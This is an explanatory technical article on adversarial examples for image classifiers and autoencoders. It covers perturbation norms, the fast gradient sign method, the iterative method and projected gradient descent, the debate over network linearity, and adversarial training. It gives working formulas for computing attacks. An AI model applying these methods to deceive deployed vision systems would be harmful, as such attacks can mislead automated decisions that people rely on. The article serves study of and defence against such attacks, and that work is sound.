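# L-infinity-bounded adversarial examples: the trade-off between imperceptibility and attack strength

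## What an adversarial example is and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. The attacker raises some pixel values a little and lowers others. A person still sees the same photograph, but a network that labeled the original correctly labels the altered version as something else. The array of changes that the attacker adds to the image is called the perturbation.

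Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013. Defence remains an open problem. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke.

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the model would be correct to answer "dog". Every attack worth studying therefore limits the perturbation, which makes the attack somewhat weaker. A common limit is to let each pixel value change by no more than a small fixed amount, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) does for its fast one-step attack. The question is then how far an attack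 can move the model's output at a given visibility.

### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output that label. One of their networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They show randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the perturbation. Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

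In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.065 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The damage therefore comes from choosing whether to brighten or darken each pixel, rather than from the size of the change alone.

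The "ostrich" attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) states both aims formally, with g for the classifier, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. A targeted attacker wants g(x′) = t for a chosen label t, while an untargeted attacker wants g(x′) ≠ g(x). Both must keep the distance between x and x′ within a limit.

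Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked MNIST digits, targeting each wrong label in turn. With one of their best methods, the hardest label for a given digit needed a perturbation about three times as large as the easiest. A claim that a small change "fools" a model therefore means little unless we know whether the attack was targeted.

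### What the attacker tries to move

A classifier first computes a score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Because of the softmax step, equal changes in logits can produce very different changes in probability. In a two-class classifier, if the correct class leads by 12 in logits, its probability is above 99.99%. Reducing the lead by 8, to 4, only lowers the probability to 98%. Reducing it by another 8, so that the correct class trails by 4, lowers the probability to 2%. A user would notice only the second change. Curves of attack strength can therefore look very different depending on whether they plot logits or probabilities.

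The hidden layers lie between the pixels and the logits, and each computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations that a layer produces for an image are the image's hidden representation at that layer. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) attacked CaffeNet, a photograph classifier that takes in 154,587 values (227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values each) and has 4,096 activations at one of its last layers. An attacker can ignore the label and try to change an image so that these 4,096 activations match those of a completely different photograph.

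Other models, such as autoencoders, output a whole image. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and a decoder network builds an image from that list. The two are trained together to reproduce the input image. For example, the MNIST models in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) compressed 784 pixels into 20 latent variables.

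An ordinary autoencoder assigns each image a single latent vector. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that nothing in its training stops these vectors from bunching into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and the decoder can't be expected to produce a sensible image from a vector in an empty region. A variational autoencoder addresses this by having its encoder output a probability distribution, usually a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The model draws a latent vector at random from that distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training also penalizes distributions that stray far from a common reference distribution. This keeps the latent space well filled, so the decoder can turn fresh random draws into new images. An attacker who targets the latent layer of such a model therefore tries to match a distribution rather than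 a single point.

Attacks on autoencoders can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker tries to ruin the reconstruction, while a targeted attacker tries to make the decoder produce a specific other image. The targeted attacker's success is a matter of degree, because a reconstruction can resemble the target more or less closely.

### Three norms on three pixels

To limit a perturbation one needs a single number for its size, and a norm supplies one. Write the perturbation as r = (r₁, …, rₙ), one entry for each pixel value. In a colour image each pixel has three values, and each of them counts separately. Three norms matter here:

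- L-infinity: ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L1: ‖r‖₁ = |r₁| + … + |rₙ|, the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

With an image of only three grey pixels, and changes counted in steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the norms already disagree:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
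|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, −4, 4) | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two perturbations satisfy an L-infinity limit of 4, but the third exceeds it. The first and third satisfy an L2 limit of 6, but the second exceeds it. An L-infinity limit therefore allows a change across the whole picture as long as no single pixel changes much, while an L2 limit allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture stays the same.

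### Units, and the totals that a limit allows

The usual symbol for the largest L-infinity norm that an attacker may use is ε, though Sabour and colleagues write δ. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide by 255 first, so that values run from 0 to 1 and one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Sabour and colleagues mostly used a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 0.039 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1. Their limit is more than six times as large, about 64 steps, and a viewer can hardly miss a change of that size. They defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty, which is a weaker standard than invisibility.

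Even a decimal ε can be misread if the pixel scale isn't stated. Goodfellow and colleagues use an ε of 0.007 for the photograph classifier GoogLeNet, which equals one step in the image file's pixel values after GoogLeNet converts them to real numbers. A reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would calculate nearly two steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the norm and the radius in its definition of a robust classifier. The scale should be part of the definition too, because the radius alone doesn't show how large the change to the image is.

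The size of the image also affects how large the total change can be. If each of n values changes by the full ε, the squares add up to nε², so the L2 norm is ε√n, the largest the limit allows. An MNIST digit has 784 values, whose square root is 28, so a limit of 0.25 allows an L2 norm of up to 7.0. A CaffeNet input has 154,587 values, whose square root is about 393, so a limit of 10/255 allows up to about 15.4. The limit on each value is less than a sixth of the one for MNIST, but the maximum L2 norm is more than twice as large.

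An L2 limit of 7.0 on the digit would permit the same even change. It would also let an attacker turn 49 pixels from black to white, enough to paint a solid 7-by-7 square over the digit. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 rules this out. Szegedy and colleagues adjust for image size by dividing the L2 norm by √n, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. Their 0.065 on MNIST corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.8.

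These norms are proxies for visibility, and Carlini and Wagner say that none of them measures human perception perfectly. Two other measures come closer to comparing how images look. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images instead of subtracting one from the other pixel by pixel. LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), runs both images through a trained network and adds up the differences between their activations, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. A lower LPIPS score means the images look more alike.

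### Fixing the size or fixing the price

There are two main ways to write down the attacker's problem, and much of the disagreement over autoencoders turns on the difference. In a limited attack the attacker sets ε beforehand and then does as much damage as possible:

maximize loss(x + r, y) over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here y is the correct label, the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. A targeted attacker instead minimizes the loss for the chosen label or the distance to the chosen representation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form, with a set of allowed perturbations around each image, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial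 examples this way. The limit sets the perturbation's maximum size in advance, but the attack may reach its target or fall well short.

A penalized attack has no ceiling. The attacker pays for size at a fixed rate C:

minimize loss(x + r, t) + C · ‖r‖ over r, subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Now both the result and the size are open, and the attacker learns them only when the search is over. A high C yields a faint perturbation and a weak attack, a low C the reverse. (Carlini and Wagner attach their constant to the loss, so in their paper a higher value means a stronger attack.)

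Szegedy and colleagues had wanted something else again, which was to fix the result and find the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimize ‖r‖₂ over r, subject to f(x + r) = t and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

where f(x + r) is the label that the network gives. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they solved the penalized one over and over, adjusting the constant to find the smallest perturbation that still produced the label. The method needs a clear test of success, and a classifier provides one, because the label either changes or it doesn't. An autoencoder provides none, and Tabacof and colleagues could not settle on a single C for that reason.

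Carlini and Wagner point out that, for some value of the constant, the penalized problem has the same best solution as the problem that requires the attack to succeed. But a search finds only an approximate solution, and the constant affects how good it is. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with a constant below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations than necessary.

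The L-infinity norm also makes a poor penalty. As Xu and colleagues note, it depends only on the largest change, so shrinking any of the others doesn't reduce the penalty. For their L-infinity attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the penalty with a threshold, which they lowered step by step until the attack no longer worked. This is one reason the L-infinity norm usually appears in attacks that limit the size of the change, and the L2 norm in attacks that penalize it. Papers that report different trade-offs between visibility and strength therefore often differ in both the norm and the form of the problem, and a fair comparison has to separate the effects of the two.

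## The fast gradient sign method: small changes to every pixel that add up

An ordinary 8-bit image file can't record differences smaller than one step in pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues base their limit on pixel changes on this fact. They argue that if two inputs differ in every pixel by less than the sensor or file format can record, a classifier has no good reason to label them differently, at least when the classes are well separated. The limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel rather than the total, because each pixel is rounded separately.

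This reasoning supports only very small limits. The one-step limit for GoogLeNet is borderline, and the 64-step limit for MNIST is far too large. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the choice of norm reasonable but arbitrary, since a change of ε in the top left corner and a change of ε across the whole picture have the same L-infinity norm but don't look equally large.

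Perturbations also have a practical lower bound, because saving an image as an 8-bit file erases any change smaller than half a step between pixel values. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) mention such perturbations in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, the manual for a collection of standard attacks. These perturbations change the answer of a model that accepts 32-bit numbers, but an attacker who must supply a normal image file can't use them.

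### From a weighted sum to a network

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the list of weights and r for the perturbation. The score of the altered image is then

w·(x + r) = w·x + w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ

Each of the added terms involves only one pixel, so the attacker can choose every pixel's change independently. With |rᵢ| ≤ ε, the most that pixel i can add is ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets it by brightening the pixel by ε where the weight is positive and darkening it by ε where the weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore r = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

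ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring signs. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the perturbation as plain sign(w) at this point, which must be a slip. Tanay and Griffin quote it with the ε put back.)

Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, the weights all have size 0.05 but differ in sign, and ε is 0.1, or about 25 file steps. If the attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, and all 784 add 3.9. If the attacker picks each sign at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, equally likely to raise or lower the score. Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, but the first moves the score 28 times as far.

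If the score is the correct class's lead over its only rival, a lead of 2 means a probability of 88% for the correct class. The random perturbation changes that probability by a percentage point or two. The chosen perturbation, with its signs reversed to lower the score, turns the lead into a deficit of 1.9 and reduces the probability to 13%.

Pixels have to stay between black and white, so if the attack calls for darkening a pixel that is already black, that contribution is lost. MNIST digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels. If half of the changes would push pixels out of range, the attack in the example would gain only about 2.

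A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like one. Let J(x, y) be the loss for image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇J lists how steeply the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and for a small perturbation

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J·r

The gradient now stands where the weights stood, and the same argument gives

r = ε·sign(∇J)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives the whole gradient in one backward pass, and the attacker then takes a single step. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead steps in the direction that decreases the loss for the chosen label. For logistic regression, a two-class model that turns one weighted sum into a probability, the method is exact, so no other perturbation within ε increases the loss more,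 if we ignore the limits on pixel values at black and white.

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but discards its steepness, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss changes by the full ε, just like the most influential one. FGSM therefore almost always produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√n, the largest that the limit allows. The L-infinity limit does not penalize the extra changes, but a viewer may still see them. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. With an L-infinity limit, the loss rises by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. With an L2 limit, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so pixels with steeper slopes change more, and the loss rises by about the limit times the gradient's L2 norm. The formula for FGSM in the cleverhans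 manual omits the sign, so it describes an L2-type step that does not limit each pixel's change to ε.

### How the effect depends on the number of pixels

The limit ε applies to each pixel, but the total effect, εmn, grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a linear model can have adversarial examples simply because its input has enough dimensions. With weights of 0.05, changing every pixel by one file step adds only 0.15 to the score of a digit image. The same change would add 30 to the score of a photograph with the 154,587 values that CaffeNet takes as input.

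That comparison assumes that the weights stay the same size as the image grows, but in practice they shrink. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that engineers usually start a network with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, because otherwise the activations would grow with the number of inputs. The effect of a fixed ε then grows with √n instead of n, and the 30 in the example becomes about 2.2. They prove this √n growth for a wide class of networks before training. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 photographs to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, while the L1 norm of the gradient still grew with √n.

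Tanay and Griffin doubt that dimension matters. They argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score of the clean image also grows with the number of pixels n, so the ratio between the attack's effect and the original score stays constant. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, with slight random noise added. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Divided by √n, that is 0.16 per pixel in both cases, and the altered digits looked equally damaged.

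Enlarging the picture made networks more vulnerable in one experiment but did not change a linear classifier's vulnerability in the other. The most likely reason is regularization, which penalizes a model for large weights or steep gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the growth in vulnerability with √n flattened and eventually disappeared as they regularized their networks more strongly. Tanay and Griffin regularized their linear classifier enough to lose some accuracy. Their argument also requires the weights to align with the image. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the clean score grows only with √n, and the attack's effect grows faster.

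Copying or interpolating pixels adds no detail, so both experiments are somewhat artificial. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large photographs to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels per side. They trained separate networks at each size and used repeated gradient steps to look for the smallest perturbation that worked, measuring the mean squared change instead of the largest one. For 90% of food photographs, a root-mean-square change of 4.5 file steps or less fooled the most robust network at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels, 1.9 steps were enough.

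The number of values per image rises 39-fold between those sizes, so the √n rule predicts a drop by a factor of about 6. Four undefended networks tested on the same photographs showed drops by factors of roughly 2.5 to 5. On a set of AI-generated pictures, where the networks had to name the generator, the factor reached about 10 for two of the four. The direction of the change is consistent, but its rate varies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of images or the design of the networks.

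### The ceiling for one model and one image

For a given model and photograph, the number of pixels and the weights are fixed, so an attacker can vary only ε. The effect on a linear score can't exceed ε‖w‖₁. In the example with 784 pixels, ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, so overturning a lead of 2 requires an ε of at least 2/39.2, or 0.051, which is 13 file steps. A lead of 8 requires 52 steps, which a viewer will notice. Papernot and colleagues describe the same trade-off for FGSM in general, where a larger ε makes a wrong label more likely but the change easier for a person to detect.

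The ceiling applies to a single score. An attacker who wants to move several scores must use the same change to each pixel for all of them, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that usually no perturbation is aligned with the weights of every class. Suppose an attacker wants to raise two of the digit classifier's scores, and their weights are unrelated. On about half of the pixels, the two weights have the same sign, so one change raises both scores. On the rest, any change that raises one score lowers the other. Each score then gains about 2 instead of 3.9. With a hundred unrelated scores, each gains only about 0.3. Unlike an attack on a label, an attack on a whole hidden layer or output image faces this problem, although the outputs of a real network are rarely unrelated.

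For a deep network, ε times the L1 norm of the gradient estimates the maximum increase in the loss but does not bound it, because the gradient changes as the input changes. If FGSM fails at some ε, another perturbation within the same limit may still succeed.

### What the attack did to trained classifiers

With GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrate the method on one photograph. At an ε of 0.007, the label changed while the picture looked the same. They give no error rate for GoogLeNet, so the demonstration doesn't tell us how often so small a change is enough. Their error rates come from smaller images and larger limits:

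| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |

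A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

The CIFAR-10 limit is on a different scale from the others. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the photographs to give their values a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the limit is a fifth of that. They don't convert the limit into steps in the original pixel values, so the 87.15% error rate can't be compared with the MNIST figures as if the perturbations were equally visible.

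Logistic regression shows the mechanism most clearly. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s but 99% of attacked ones, far worse than guessing, because the attack pushes nearly every digit across the decision boundary. The attack adds the same perturbation to every 3 and its negative to every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a person wouldn't recognize this pattern as related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagree, because the weights look to them like an average 3 minus an average 7. Since the change is also plainly visible, they doubt that it belongs with the imperceptible noise that changes GoogLeNet's answer. They are clearly right about visibility. The 99% error rate at 64 file steps is evidence of how small contributions add up, but it is little evidence of what an attacker can do unseen.

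As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on digits with a random value between −ε and +ε added to each pixel. Under FGSM, the two networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training on random changes of the full permitted size gave almost no protection, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out, unlike those chosen by FGSM.

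The last row of the table shows that a generative model was also vulnerable to the attack. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, which might have made it less confident about unnatural images, but it mislabelled 97.5% of the attacked digits, compared with 0.88% of the unaltered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues scored its labels but didn't measure how far the attack moved its reconstructions of the images. We can't infer that from the labelling errors, because a label changes as soon as one score narrowly passes another, while a reconstruction has to change in many pixels before anyone would call it a different digit.

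### Whether networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues propose that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. On this view, small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output, as they do in a weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues had instead guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny, scattered pockets that a highly nonlinear network creates.

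Besides the success of FGSM itself, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offers three pieces of evidence that linearity is the cause. First, when ε was increased along the FGSM direction for an image of a 4, a maxout network's ten logits changed almost linearly. The wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Second, the RBF network, the least linear model in the table, was wrong less often and had almost no confidence in its mistakes. Third, different models tended to make the same mistakes. Among examples that both the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%. These results suggest that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier,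 although the logit plot covers only one image.

Linearity can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can lack them. Tanay and Griffin built a set of 100-by-100 images (10,000 pixels) whose left half is random noise and whose right half is entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Its answer changes only when the right half is shifted past middle grey, and by then a person would also hesitate.

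Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption about real networks directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line between two images its outputs change linearly, with a bend wherever some unit switches between zero and a positive value. They found a way to locate every bend exactly instead of sampling points along the line, which could miss some. They then counted the linear pieces per unit of distance on the line from an image to its FGSM version.

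The line in the FGSM direction crossed many linear pieces, whereas it would lie within one if the linear explanation held literally. It also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10, so FGSM tends to pick directions in which the network is unusually nonlinear. On MNIST, however, the random line crossed at least as many pieces for about a quarter of the images.

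The number of bends doesn't show how sharp they are, and a thousand slight bends could still form a nearly straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path from it. These differed by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

The network is not linear between the original image and the perturbed one, but it is less clear whether this undermines the attack. For the step to work, the loss has to keep rising along the line between the two images, and the gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting this. The gradient can also grow. If it kept its direction but became three and a half times as long, it would differ from the starting gradient by 250% of that gradient's length, and the attack would do better than the linear approximation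 predicted.

The size of the step also matters. Sotoudeh and Thakur's example uses a perturbation of 3%, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear approximation on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5% of the pixel range. At that size, the average length of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, however they had trained it. Penalizing the gradient during training also protected networks about as well as training them on multi-step attacks. They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, meaning that the gradient at the original image already captures it. A linear approximation gets better as the step shrinks, so the two results can both be true.

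There are also proofs for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of a two-layer network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that adversarial examples also exist in deeper networks, because the functions these networks compute are very close to linear. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove the one-step result for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when their activations are smooth versions of the ReLU.

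They show that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant a and its slope at the image is at least some constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so the slope stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and the sign flips. The network doesn't have to be linear, as long as its gradient stays roughly constant near the image. The distance is measured in L2 and doesn't grow with the size of the image, so the change per pixel shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived. However, all of these proofs concern networks before training, not the trained classifiers that someone would want to attack.

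Many small changes that all push the same way add up, while random ones mostly cancel, and for small ε the gradient at the original image predicts much of the damage. The claim that linearity is the flaw that makes networks vulnerable is much less well supported. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks with a method called DiffAI had only about a third as many linear pieces per unit of distance as ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

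*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises the further difficulty that attacks that take many small steps, such as projected gradient descent, beat FGSM. If a network were linear throughout the region that ε allows, FGSM's single step would already give the best perturbation, and extra steps would not improve on it.

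## Repeated steps within the same limit, and classifiers trained to resist them

FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image. An attacker who takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can find a more damaging image within the same limit ε on the change to any pixel.

### Many small moves in place of one

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image x and repeats three operations:

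1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Change every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the result. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and so does any value below 0 or above 255.

Written as a formula, with k counting the moves,

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one pixel level on the 0–255 scale. They ran 1.25ε iterations for limits up to 16 levels and ε + 4 iterations for larger ones, so an attack with an ε of 8 computes ten gradients.

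Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, follows the same scheme. "Projected" means that after each step the attack returns to the nearest point in the allowed region. For an L-infinity limit, this is the same as the clipping in operation 3. In practice, the difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the limit instead of the original image.

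An example with two grey pixels shows what the extra gradients are worth. Let the pixels have the values 100 and 150, let ε be 4, and write a and b for the changes to the first and second pixel. Suppose that the loss rises by 3a + b − ab/2. At the original image the slopes are 3 and 1, so brightening either pixel raises the loss. FGSM adds 4 to both, and the loss rises by 12 + 4 − 8 = 8. The iterative method with an α of 3 goes a different way:

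| Move | Slopes before the move | Values before clipping | Values after clipping | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 1 | 103, 153 | 103, 153 | 7.5 |
| Second | 1.5 and −0.5 | 106, 150 | 104, 150 | 12 |

The second move would raise the first pixel to 106, so clipping returns it to 104. The second pixel reverses direction and gets darker, because brightening it lowers the loss once the first pixel is brighter. Two more moves bring the second pixel down to 146. The loss has then risen by 16, which is twice the increase from FGSM and the largest possible within the limit.

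In this example, every starting point leads to the same corner of the allowed region. The loss of a real network has many peaks, and repeated random starts let the attacker try several of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, but acknowledge that a much higher peak could exist where gradient steps don't find it.

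### How success grows with the limit

Kurakin and colleagues tested both attacks on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images and limits (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Even at the smallest limits, FGSM halved the share of images the network labelled correctly. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32, and sank slowly to almost zero at 128, where people couldn't recognize the pictures either.

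The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at limits below 48 and left images recognizable even at fairly high limits. A pixel whose change reverses direction between steps often ends up well inside its limit, while FGSM moves nearly every pixel the full distance. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in both attack strength and visibility.

A curve of attack success against ε must level off, because each image can add to it only once. For a given attack, each image has some smallest ε at which its predicted label changes, and the curve counts the images that have reached that threshold. On an undefended network, most images reach it at a small ε. Raising ε further may make the network more confident in its wrong answers, but the error rate doesn't measure confidence.

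FGSM's curve levelled off while many images still had their correct labels, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two-pixel example suggests another cause, which is that a larger limit only moves FGSM further in the direction that worked near the starting point, even after that direction stops raising the loss. In that example, FGSM raises the loss by 4ε − ε²/2, which peaks at 8 when ε is 4 and returns to zero when ε is 8. The best perturbation within a limit of 8 would raise it by 48.

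The iterative method also stopped improving at limits above 48, perhaps partly because it makes too few moves. Above a limit of 16, it makes only four more moves than a pixel needs to go from its original value to the edge, so a pixel that moves backwards more than twice can't reach the edge.

An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore tried a targeted version that steers each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog. Although this is harder, the attack still made the network mislabel most of the images it had classified correctly, even at fairly small limits.

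### Training on the attacker's images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014, giving equal weight to clean and altered digits. Their maxout network's error rate under FGSM at an ε of 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

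The 17.9% is the error rate under the same attack that the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM images learn to recognize that narrow set of perturbations and have no resistance to PGD. They wrote the training goal as a min-max problem, with θ for the network's weights:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum of J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

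The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the developer tries to make that maximum as small as possible. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, this adjustment also lowers the inner maximum, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments reported in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks".

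Adversarial training can reduce how far an attack with a given ε moves a linear classifier's score. It favours weights that add more to the correct class's lead than to the largest change the attack can make, ε‖w‖₁. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, that largest change was 3.9. If 600 of those pixels contribute little to the clean lead, training can reduce their weights to almost zero, and the same ε can then move the score by only about 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in their maxout network, whose weights became much more localized after adversarial training.

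On MNIST at an ε of 0.3, FGSM reduced an ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4%. A network trained against PGD kept 95.6%. For CIFAR-10 they trained against PGD at 8 file steps and then tried several attacks on one network, all with that limit:

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 moves | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
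| PGD, 7 moves | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 moves | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 moves | The network itself | 45.8% |

Accuracy at the same ε ranges from 45.8% to 86.0%, depending on what the attacker knows and how long the search runs, so a robustness figure reported with only ε is nearly meaningless.

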